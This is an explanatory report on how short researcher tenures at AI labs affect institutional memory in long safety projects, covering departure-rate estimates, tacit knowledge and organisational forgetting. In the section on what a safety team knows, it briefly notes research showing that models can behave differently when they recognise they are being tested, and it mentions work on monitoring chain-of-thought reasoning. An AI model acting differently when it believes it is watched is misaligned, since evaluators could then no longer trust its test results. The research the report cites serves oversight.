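# Short researcher tenures and institutional memory in long-running AI safety projects

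## How safety researchers at AI companies come and go

AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems trustworthy, which includes getting them to do what people intend and detecting when they do something else. Much of this work takes years. Many of the researchers work for a small number of companies, and during a long project they may join a competitor, start their own company, lose their job or move to another team. This raises the question of what happens to a project when people leave before it is finished.

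### What the research is

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), covers only technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and excludes policy. It divides this research into assessing risks, building systems that meet a specification, and monitoring systems after release. It uses the narrower term "alignment" for creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour.

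AI safety is a fairly young field. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky first raised the concern that a system far more capable than people could lead to catastrophe. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that concern into five technical problems that researchers could work on.

Interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, is one kind of work that takes years. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to examine the model to find out. According to the paper's history of the subject, Chris Olah and colleagues argued in 2017 that networks contain features that people can recognise, and in 2020 they began the "Circuits" programme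 to trace how these features connect into algorithms. By mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). This research line, a connected series of studies on one problem by one approach, had by then lasted seven years, and Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness among the open problems.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes one technique, breaking a task that is hard to judge into smaller tasks that are easier to judge. The problem has had a name since 2016, but ten years later *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress only in limited scenarios and no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.

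The theory of agents, often called agent foundations, is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to hold beliefs and pursue goals. Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does, so it can't explain how an agent should bet on the 50th digit of pi before calculating it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces the formal framework behind much of this work to 2005 and a serious model of reasoning under such uncertainty to 2016. It describes only a "hope" that the model would lead to a theory of how to place such bets.

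### Why so much of it happens inside frontier labs

Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Safety work gathers there partly because these models are so expensive to develop. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing power and staff, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, which tracks the field, identified none from academia. In a survey of academic AI researchers that same year, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the chips that run AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more.

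Researchers join the labs for access as much as for money. The labs have internal models more capable than any they offer to the public, so a researcher who wants to study the most capable models more or less has to work there. The labs also have records that outsiders lack. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists logs of how people use the models, safety incident reports, data for fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour) and internal evaluation results.

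One proposal in Google DeepMind's research agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is to use interpretability tools to help humans oversee models. The tools would highlight the claims in a model's reasoning that it is least confident about, and a human rater could then question those claims. Researchers need access to the model's internals to test this properly.

However, a job inside a lab does not guarantee access to computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes how safety research, capability research (work on making models stronger) and paying customers compete for the same chips. The paper's reference case gives capability research 50% of the computing power, customers 45% and safety research 5%. These are starting values for a model, not a report of any company's actual allocation.

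Some safety research can be done outside the frontier labs. The theory of agents needs little computing power, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), a text on the subject, cites several works from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. A lot of interpretability research also happens outside the companies. Only one author of the survey by Barez and colleagues lists a frontier lab as an affiliation, and most of the others work at universities. The labs also run access programmes for outside researchers, and *After the Award* (2026) cites schemes at OpenAI and Anthropic. But according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, outside access often fails to show the internals that matter for safety. Work that needs unreleased models therefore depends heavily on a handful of employers, and a researcher who leaves one of them loses access to its models on the last day.

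### How a project loses a person

Some safety researchers choose on their own to join a rival or found a company, and competitors recruit others. Employers can also dismiss researchers or reassign them to other work. Outsiders often have trouble telling which of these has happened.

Anthropic is the best-known case of researchers leaving to found a company. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years, and that he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project with less product development and more research. The announcement was friendly and mentioned no disagreement. In 2026, the New Indian Express described disagreements with OpenAI's leadership over how to build AI, and said that the group launched Anthropic four weeks after leaving. All seven co-founders it named had worked at OpenAI. They included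 Amodei, who had run a safety team there, his sister Daniela, who had been vice president of safety and policy, and Chris Olah, whose interpretability work is described above. OpenAI's safety research therefore lost several senior people at about the same time.

Recruitment by a competitor reached a new scale in 2025, when Meta set out to catch up with the leading labs. Fortune (2025) published the memo of 30 June in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and named 11 researchers who had just joined or were about to. In *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, Jackson (2025) counts seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a hardware company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that "Missionaries will beat mercenaries", according to a Wired report that Semafor relayed.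 The memo describes each recruit's previous work, in areas such as reasoning models, voice, image generation and the early stages of training, but none of the 11 descriptions mentions safety. The episode is good evidence that a rich competitor can take several people from one lab within weeks, but only indirect evidence about safety projects.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab with several co-founders who had also worked at OpenAI. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that two of them, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, were coming back, together with Sam Schoenholz from the founding team. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, give two accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati reportedly told her staff that the company had fired him over "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who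 hired him, said that the move had been planned for several weeks and that OpenAI did not share the concerns. Depending on which account one accepts, his exit could be recorded as a dismissal, a recruitment or a move to a rival, and any count of departures by type will run into similar conflicts.

Neither Metz nor Zoph stayed long. Metz joined Meta in August 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*), and Zoph announced the same week that he was going to Google DeepMind, according to CNA's *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*. Andrew Tulloch, another co-founder, had left Thinking Machines for Meta in late 2025. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that by September 2026 he was leaving Meta too, and that he had delayed his departure until the company launched its new models.

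Lilian Weng's departure from Thinking Machines is the most relevant one for safety research. She had led OpenAI's Safety Systems team before leaving in 2024. In July 2026 she stepped down from Thinking Machines because of stress and illness, and she rejoined OpenAI within days (Constantin, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*, 2026). Her exit left two of the original six co-founders at Thinking Machines, according to *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Her new work at OpenAI concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to help build better AI systems. OpenAI regained someone who knew its safety work from the inside, but it did not hire her to resume that work.

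Safety specialists also make ordinary job moves between rival companies. Andrea Vallone left OpenAI for Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026. In her three years at OpenAI, she had founded the Model Policy research team and led work on how models should respond to users in emotional distress. Her new manager, Jan Leike, had headed safety research at OpenAI until May 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

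A company can dismiss safety researchers within months of hiring them. In June 2026 Meta took on the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a startup that looked for weaknesses in AI systems and built safeguards against them. Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, reported that they were out by 2 October. One of the founders was Dawn Song, who had sat on the committee that drafted the Singapore priorities. A Meta spokesman said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, he also attributed the separation to differences in working approach and said the company remained committed to safety work. The team's four months at Meta were too short for any of the research described above.

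Reassignment is the hardest loss to see from outside, because nobody leaves the company. When OpenAI disbanded its AGI readiness team in October 2024, other departments absorbed it. Google DeepMind staff heard at a meeting on 6 August 2026 that some teams were moving out of the lab and into Google's corporate structure, according to a Reuters report based on two sources and repeated by CNA. CNA's version does not name the teams, so they may or may not include safety researchers. For a project, reassignment can have much the same effect as a resignation, except that the person is still at the company to answer questions.

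People leave for reasons that include pay and the chance to hold or sell shares, especially in companies that may soon go public, according to Kahn and Goldman and to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Researchers also tell Axios that they care about computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Others leave because they disagree with their employer. In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Within about a week of her resignation, Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research, also resigned and wrote about how hard it was to make sure that principles really guided actions. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* covered both resignations.

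Axios also claims that frequent departures can interrupt research programmes, because these depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that work together over long periods. This is plausible, but the article offers no measurement of it. There is little direct evidence from inside AI companies, so much of the evidence has to come from studies of other scientists, inventors, engineers and factories.

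The claim breaks down into four questions. How long do safety researchers stay with one employer? What knowledge leaves with them? Does their line of research follow them to the new employer, continue without them, or stop? Which projects do people choose if they expect to leave in two years and the work needs five?

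## How long researchers stay, and how to measure it

A completed stay is the time from when a researcher joins an employer to when they leave, so it is known only after they have left. Elapsed tenure is how long a current employee has been there so far. A retention rate is the share of a group of hires who are still there after a stated time, often two years. The departure rate is the yearly rate at which current staff leave.

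Someone planning a five-year safety project would want to know how long completed stays last. But at a fast-growing lab, most employees joined recently and have not left yet, so journalists and data firms report retention or elapsed tenure instead. "Tenure" can easily be mistaken for the completed stay. If a lab opened two years ago, has hired steadily since and has never lost anyone, its retention is 100% but its average elapsed tenure is only one year. A reader who took that year for a completed stay would think that people leave quickly.

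### What the datasets cover

Most publicly available figures on tenure come from firms that reconstruct careers from LinkedIn profiles and other public information. These figures cover all employees or all technical employees, and none separates out safety researchers.

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks more than 650 million people's careers, compared what share of their recruits companies still employed after two years. Anthropic had kept 80%, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. The Meta figure covers the whole company, because LinkedIn does not list its AI division separately.

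Press accounts differ on whom SignalFire counted. SignalFire's own wording is "employees hired at least 2 years ago", so everyone in the group could have completed two years. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, describes them as employees "hired over the last two years", which would include people who had joined the month before. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, they joined between 2021 and early 2023, which fits SignalFire's wording and is probably right.

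If so, the Anthropic group was small. The Information put Anthropic's headcount at 85 at the start of 2023, so SignalFire can't have followed many more than 100 people there. In a group that size, chance alone could move the result by about eight percentage points either way. The difference between Anthropic and DeepMind could therefore be due to chance, but the 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is probably real.

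LinkedIn data has other weaknesses. People write their own profiles and may be slow to update them. Two engineers had reportedly moved from Anthropic to Meta without changing theirs, according to TechRepublic. Nolan's 2025 article says DeepMind holds some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to 12 months, during which they draw a salary but do no work. Their profiles may still show them as employed long after they have stopped working on their projects. SignalFire also published its figures in May 2025, just before Meta's recruitment drive, so they don't reflect its effects.

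The best-known tenure figure for OpenAI, an average of around 16 months for US employees, is second-hand. Yu reports it in a careers guide to OpenAI, using figures from Live Data Technologies, a workforce data firm. TalentProfile, a website about hiring, credits the data to Live Data and the analysis to Business Insider. The data covers 1,300 LinkedIn profiles between January 2023 and March 2026, at a company that grew to more than 4,000 people. Yu calls 16 months "long enough to ship, short enough to keep the network fluid", treating it as the time people spend at OpenAI before they leave. However, an average for "employees" most naturally means how long current employees have worked there so far.

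Zeki Data, a British data firm, has the largest of these datasets on technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's findings on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, compiled from public information in August 2026. Zeki leaves out managers and executives, so it may miss some of the people who lead research projects, and it warns that it may undercount.

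Zeki measures headcount growth, hiring and departures. Since 2022, technical headcount has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI, 152% at Anthropic and 27% at Google DeepMind. In 2025, OpenAI hired 5.7 people for every one who left, Anthropic 22 and Meta three. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly two in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic hired a quarter of the people DeepMind lost over the previous year, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%.

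At two joiners per leaver, DeepMind would still be gaining specialists in language and multimodal models, only more slowly than it gained other staff. Nolan describes a net loss because 19.2% of leavers specialised in these areas and only 15.6% of joiners did. But for every 100 people who left, 200 would join, so DeepMind would lose about 19 of these specialists and gain about 31.

### From retention to departure rates

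Retention over two years can be turned into a departure rate with one strong assumption: every employee faces the same rate h, whatever their job and however long they have been there. The share of a group still present after t years is then e^(−ht), and the average completed stay is 1/h. Rearranging for two years gives

h = −ln(retention) / 2.

For OpenAI this is −ln(0.67)/2, or 0.20 a year, and the average completed stay is five years. For Anthropic the rate is 0.11 a year and the average stay is nine years. A rate of 0.20 means that about 18% of a group leaves in the first 12 months, since the group shrinks as people go. These estimates depend heavily on which cohort SignalFire counted. If it had counted everyone who joined during the previous two years, the average recruit would have had only about a year to leave, and the same percentages would mean rates of about 0.43 at OpenAI and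 0.23 at Anthropic.

Elapsed tenure also depends on growth. Suppose a company's headcount N grows at a continuous rate g. It has to hire enough people to replace leavers and to grow, so it hires (g + h)N people a year. Recruits from a years ago are scarcer among today's staff for two reasons: the company was smaller then and hired fewer people, by a factor of e^(−ga), and some of them have since left, which multiplies the number by e^(−ha). Average elapsed tenure is therefore

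1 / (g + h).

Zeki's yearly percentages first have to be converted into continuous rates. Growth of 97% a year is ln(1.97), or 0.68, and growth of 152% is ln(2.52), or 0.92.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year retention (SignalFire) | 67% | 80% | 78% |
| Departure rate, h | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Average completed stay, 1/h | 5 years | 9 years | 8 years |
| Yearly growth in technical staff (Zeki) | 97% | 152% | 27% |
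| Continuous growth rate, g | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Average elapsed tenure, 1/(g + h) | 14 months | 12 months | 33 months |

Anthropic retains its staff better than OpenAI, but its average tenure is shorter because it is growing faster. DeepMind's retention is almost the same as Anthropic's, but its average tenure is nearly three times as long.

Counting only people who have left still underestimates how long recruits stay. In a growing company, most people who could leave this year joined recently, so most who do leave have had short stays. Under the same assumptions, the average stay of people leaving now is also 1/(g + h). People leaving OpenAI this year would have stayed 14 months on average, although the average recruit would stay five years.

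This is why the 16-month figure contains almost no information about departures. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. It had roughly 4,500 in March 2026, according to *OpenAI*, an organisation chart published by The Information (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026). That is continuous growth of about 0.75 a year, and a company growing at that rate would have an average elapsed tenure of 16 months even if nobody had ever left. Adding SignalFire's departure rate would lower the average to just under 13 months. With a partial sample and uneven growth, the three-month gap between that estimate and the 16-month figure is not surprising.

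Headcounts alone support the same point. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the stock-market filing described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At most 940 of the 5,300 can have been there continuously since the end of 2024, so even if nobody had left, at least 82% of the staff had been there for less than 21 months.

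### Checking the rates against hiring data

Zeki's ratios allow a check that does not use SignalFire's data. If R people arrive for each one who leaves, a company with hN departures a year has RhN arrivals. The difference is its growth, gN, so

h = g / (R − 1).

The 2025 ratios imply a departure rate of 0.68/4.7, or about 14% a year, for OpenAI and 0.92/21, or about 4%, for Anthropic. Both are lower than the rates from SignalFire, but OpenAI's is still higher than Anthropic's.

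The two sets of figures were unlikely to match, because SignalFire followed people in every occupation, most of whom had joined by early 2023, while Zeki counts only technical staff. The check also combines growth averaged since 2022 with a ratio for 2025 alone. Zeki may also have missed some departures, since new recruits may update their profiles sooner than people who have left. If it missed half of Anthropic's departures, the true ratio would be 11 and the departure rate about 9%, close to SignalFire's.

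Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports another SignalFire finding, from 2025, that Anthropic was hiring engineers 2.68 times as fast as it was losing them. The ratio was 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. Combined with Zeki's growth rates, these ratios would mean that Anthropic and OpenAI each lose two-thirds of their engineers within two years. SignalFire's own retention figures rule that out for staff as a whole, so the firm was probably measuring something different, or engineering teams were growing much more slowly than Zeki's averages suggest.

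The size of DeepMind's recent decline is also uncertain. At two arrivals per departure, the formula gives a departure rate equal to the growth rate. If DeepMind is still growing at its average pace since 2022, it is now losing about 24% of its technical staff a year, twice the rate in the table. If growth has slowed to 10%, the departure rate is also about 10%, and little has changed except hiring.

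OpenAI probably lost between 14% and 20% of its staff a year in this period, and Anthropic between 4% and 11%. The estimates of average stay are less reliable. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so nobody has stayed there nine years, and the estimate assumes that people will keep leaving at the same rate. Departure rates can change when employees become able to sell their shares or when a rival starts recruiting. They also differ between people. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) found all seven of Anthropic's co-founders still there after about five years. If each had faced the company's average departure rate of 0.11 a year, the chance of all seven staying that long would have been about 2%.

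### Whether a team stays together

A multi-year project usually depends on several people, so even a modest departure rate can break up the team. If a project has five core members who each leave independently at OpenAI's rate of 0.20 a year, each has a 45% chance of staying four years. The chance that all five stay that long is about 2% (0.45⁵), and the chance that at least one does is about 95%. On average, the team loses its first member after one year, because the combined rate for five people is one departure a year.

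So a four-year project at such a lab will probably lose people, but it will probably also keep someone who remembers how it began. The second prediction depends heavily on people leaving independently of one another, and researchers often leave together. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Within days, Love, Mascarenhas and Metz reported in *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic* that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold with him, were about to follow. In August four senior Google researchers, including the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to start a company called Discovery Loop. Mira Murati had taken 20 people from OpenAI before she announced Thinking Machines, according to a Reuters report that Nolan cited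 in 2025. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, has noticed more researchers starting companies and "bringing some of their friends with them".

To show the effect, we can change the example slightly so that each person's departure rate stays at 0.20, but 0.05 of it comes from events in which the whole team leaves at once. The 0.05 is made up, since no one has measured the real share.

| Chance after four years | All five stay | At least three stay | At least one stays |
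|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.20, independent | 2% | 40% | 95% |
| Rate 0.11, independent | 11% | 75% | 99% |
| Rate 0.20, partly in groups | 4% | 48% | 80% |

Group departures slightly raise the chance that everyone stays, because fewer people leave one by one. But the chance that nobody is left rises from 5% to 20%. Losing everyone at once is far worse for institutional memory (what an organisation can still recall and use after the people who learned it have left) than losing the same number of people over several years. When departures are gradual, those who remain can at least teach the replacements.

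The departure rate also misses teams that end while their members are still employed. One example is the AlphaFold2 team, which worked on biology rather than safety and published its main paper in 2021. Zeki counts 29 named authors and found that 13 had left DeepMind by August 2026, so more than half were still there. That is about 12% a year, almost exactly the rate that SignalFire's data implies for DeepMind as a whole, so the departure rate alone would not show that the team had ended.

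However, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the paper's authors over the previous year, according to Nolan's article on Zeki. Some moved to projects related to Gemini, Google's main AI model, and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Adler and Pritzel had changed projects before they left the company. Love and colleagues say that both worked on Gemini, Adler on AI coding and Pritzel on training models. Counting their resignations as departures from AlphaFold would therefore date the losses too late and might misidentify the cause.

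Other teams have lost people much faster than their employers have overall. Meta's Llama models began with a paper by 14 authors in February 2023, and only three of them still worked at Meta about two and a half years later, according to TechRepublic. At Meta's company-wide rate of departures, about eight would have remained. People who write a famous paper get more job offers than most employees. Journalists also have more reason to count departures from a team that has fallen apart than from one that has stayed together, so such cases overstate how quickly teams usually break up.

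### Safety staff compared with everyone else

The clearest sign that safety researchers can leave at a different rate comes from OpenAI in 2024. In November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman, most staff signed a letter supporting him. For *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low*, Sherwood News had Live Data Technologies trace the 702 people on the latest version of the letter it could find. By September 2024, only 41 had left, or about 6%. That is roughly 7% a year, well below the rate implied by SignalFire's retention figure.

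Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, gave a very different estimate for staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for systems that can do most economically valuable work. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said that only about 16 of about 30 such people were left by August. Most of the departures happened within eight months, while Kokotajlo and others were losing confidence in the company's direction.

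The two figures do not measure quite the same thing. People who signed a letter in support of Altman were probably more inclined to stay than non-signers, and Sherwood News notes that many of the prominent leavers had not signed. But only about 70 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees at the time had not signed. Even if all of them had left, the company would have lost about 14% of its employees in total.

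Kokotajlo's estimate is weaker evidence, because he made it from outside the company, published no list, and was a critic of OpenAI. Still, Goldman names ten people who left, including Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. If the group had numbered 40 and only those ten had left, it would still have lost a quarter of its members. Errors of this size are too small to explain the gap between safety staff and everyone else.

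If a project team had been five people picked at random from Kokotajlo's 30, the chance that all five were still at OpenAI in August 2024 would have been about 3%. At SignalFire's company-wide rate, the chance of keeping all five would take more than three years to fall that low. Company averages are therefore a poor guide for safety projects, at least during a dispute, but one episode at one company can't establish the normal rate for safety researchers.

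There appears to be no later public count of OpenAI's safety staff, or a comparable one for another frontier lab. Zeki's breakdown by field of the people who left DeepMind, as Nolan reports it, has no entry for safety. Later reports mostly name individuals who left. In February 2026, when Mrinank Sharma resigned after two years at Anthropic, NDTV's *'मूल्य हार रहे, प्रेशर जीत रहा'* reported a claim that at least four people had left the company within a month. One of the others, Dylan Scandinaro, had also worked on safety and became OpenAI's head of preparedness.

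Anthropic had about 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer. At an annual departure rate between 4% and 11%, between eight and 21 people would leave in an ordinary month, so the four resignations are not evidence of unusual turnover across the company. They could still be serious for safety work if a few small teams had lost their leaders, but a list of names without team sizes is not enough to tell.

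### Anthropic's listing as a test

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and many employees could begin to sell shares worth a fortune. The listing could show whether people had stayed for the work or were waiting for the money. This matters especially for safety research because, as *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports, most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. Early employees also tend to own the most valuable shares.

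On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* how many would leave. There seems to be no count of departures since the listing yet, and one from the first few weeks would be weak evidence because employees could sell only 10% of their shares at once. According to IBTimes UK, they may sell a further 35% after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists later share releases that continue beyond the results for the second quarter of 2027. After the early selling opportunities, most staff will also have to schedule their sales in advance, often by at least 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

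The limits on sales apply to former employees as well as current ones, so they do not by themselves give anyone a reason to stay. Unvested shares do, because employees normally lose them when they leave. In June 2026, about half the value of Anthropic's outstanding stock options, $50 billion out of $98 billion, had vested, so many of the longest-serving staff may have little left to vest. Financial incentives also did not keep every researcher until the listing. Jacob Coxon resigned over safety concerns in September, two months before trading began.

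A useful test would track current staff who joined by the end of 2024, at most 940 people, through 2027. At SignalFire's rate, about one in ten of them would leave in 2027. If two or three times as many left, the retention figures from before the listing would partly reflect how long people were willing to wait for their shares, and would be a bad basis for planning a project that runs to 2030.

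## What knowledge is lost when a researcher leaves

At the departure rate estimated for OpenAI, a project team of five would lose its first member after about a year on average. The harm to the project depends on what that person knew and whether anyone else knew it. Some of that knowledge will be in papers and code, and colleagues will remember some of what isn't. The rest is lost, and the team may not notice until they need it.

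### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) gives the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given angle of lean, the curvature of the turn has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not help anyone to ride.

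For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British physicists who were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Nobody he studied got one working from written sources alone, or with advice from an intermediary who had never built one. Even those who learned from someone with a working laser usually needed a long period of contact, and some still failed.

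If the leads between the capacitor and the electrodes were too long, the laser did not work. Early builders did not know that the length mattered, so they did not mention it. Someone who copied the layout of a working laser could get the length right without knowing why.

Collins described a longer delay in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Physicists in Moscow had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals, and nobody in the West repeated the result for about 20 years. A group in Glasgow managed it after working with the Russians in person. Collins distinguishes between knowledge people conceal, knowledge they don't think to mention, and knowledge they don't realise they are using. A good handover interview can bring out the second kind, but it can't do much about the third, because the person leaving does not know there is anything to say.

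### Where an organisation keeps its memory

In *Organizational Memory* (1991), James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson defined organisational memory as stored information from an organisation's history that people can use in present decisions. They located it in individuals, culture, procedures, formal roles and the physical layout of the workplace. They also counted external archives, including the memories of former employees.

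A research team's institutional memory is held in its people, routines, records, tools and relationships. Suppose a lab once wasted a month of training because of a faulty dataset and has run the same check on its data ever since. The routine preserves the lesson after everyone who remembers the accident has left. But if nobody knows why the check exists, a newcomer may remove it to save time. Similarly, a folder of old experiments is part of the institutional memory only if someone can find it, understand it and trust it enough to act on it.

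### What a safety team knows

Some AI safety researchers currently study the reasoning that models write out before they answer, known as the chain of thought. In a 2025 paper, lead authors Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta argued that developers should preserve the ability to monitor this reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, describes the paper. A team might spend four years working out when people can rely on such monitoring and lose its lead researcher in the third year.

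| What the team knows | Where most of it is | How a successor can recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Written results | Papers and internal reports | Read them and repeat the main experiments |
| Unpublished failures | Private notes and colleagues' memories | Ask former members, or run the failed experiments again |
| Working knowledge of code and training runs | Scripts, logs and the people who ran them | Rerun old jobs, if the lab has kept the models and data |
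| Judgement about which tests mislead | People | Work beside someone who has it, or learn from new mistakes |
| Trust with outside evaluators | People on both sides | Build it again over several projects |

This table applies the ideas of Collins and of Walsh and Ungson to safety research. No one appears to have measured how much each kind of knowledge contributes to a project at an AI company.

Knowledge of failed attempts is hard to recover because a successor may not know that they happened. If the team spent two months training a monitor on the wrong examples and then dropped the idea, the published paper will probably describe only the version that worked. The new lead may well have the same idea and spend another two months on it. One conversation with a former member could prevent this, if they are willing to talk and confidentiality rules allow it.

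Code is easier to recover while it still runs. A successor can read the scripts and compare the logs, but cannot always tell from them why someone chose a particular setting or threw out a batch of results. The lab may also have deleted the model the team used for its early experiments, in which case even the original researcher could not repeat them.

Judgement about tests is the hardest knowledge to put in a document. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that earlier joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, demonstrated that models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. A successor can read about that finding in an afternoon, but learning to tell from a transcript whether the model suspected a test takes practice. A lab could check whether a successor has this skill by giving them old transcripts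 that the team eventually explained, withholding the explanations, and comparing the successor's answers with the team's.

### How quickly factories forget

Most measurements of forgetting come from factories, which make the same product many times and record the hours that each one takes. The usual model treats experience as a stock of knowledge, K, which grows with production and shrinks with time:

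K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t).

Here q(t) is output in month t, and λ is the share of last month's stock that survives. If λ is 1, the firm never forgets, and K is its total output to date. If λ is 0.95, the firm loses 5% of its stock a month, so after a year without production it has 0.95¹², or 54%, left. At a constant rate of production, K levels off at q/(1 − λ), or 20 months' output when λ is 0.95, because new experience then only replaces what the firm forgets.

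Researchers can't observe K directly, so they infer λ from the hours of work, typically by assuming that each doubling of K cuts the hours per unit by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 20%, a firm with a λ of 0.95 that stopped production for a year would need about 22% more hours per unit when it restarted. With a λ of 0.75, it would need about three times as many hours per unit as before it stopped.

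In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. They estimated λ, the share of knowledge retained from one month to the next, at about 0.75, which implies that a yard would have kept only 3% of its knowledge after a year without production. This is hard to believe, because many of the same people went on doing similar work in the industry.

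In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Peter Thompson used new data on the same programme and found a much slower loss, of about 4% to 6% a month. As his correction illustrates, anything that raises the hours per ship while production is falling can look like forgetting under this method. Some yards, for example, switched to other types of vessel as the war went on.

Lanier Benkard estimated a similar rate of loss, about 4% a month, in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000). He studied a very different product, the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar airliner. When Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, the hours needed to build each aircraft rose again, which is hard to explain without forgetting.

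| | Monthly loss | Left after one year | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, shipyards | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Thompson, shipyards | 4–6% | 48–61% | 23–38% |
| Benkard, aircraft | 4% | 61% | 38% |

These percentages don't measure how much knowledge left with people. Argote and colleagues found that staff turnover had no significant effect on the shipyards' productivity. One likely reason is that the yards had divided the work into simple jobs that new workers could learn quickly. Benkard offered turnover as an explanation for the forgetting at Lockheed, but he did not estimate its effect separately. Layoffs there removed experienced workers, and under union seniority rules one layoff could move several other workers into jobs they had not done before.

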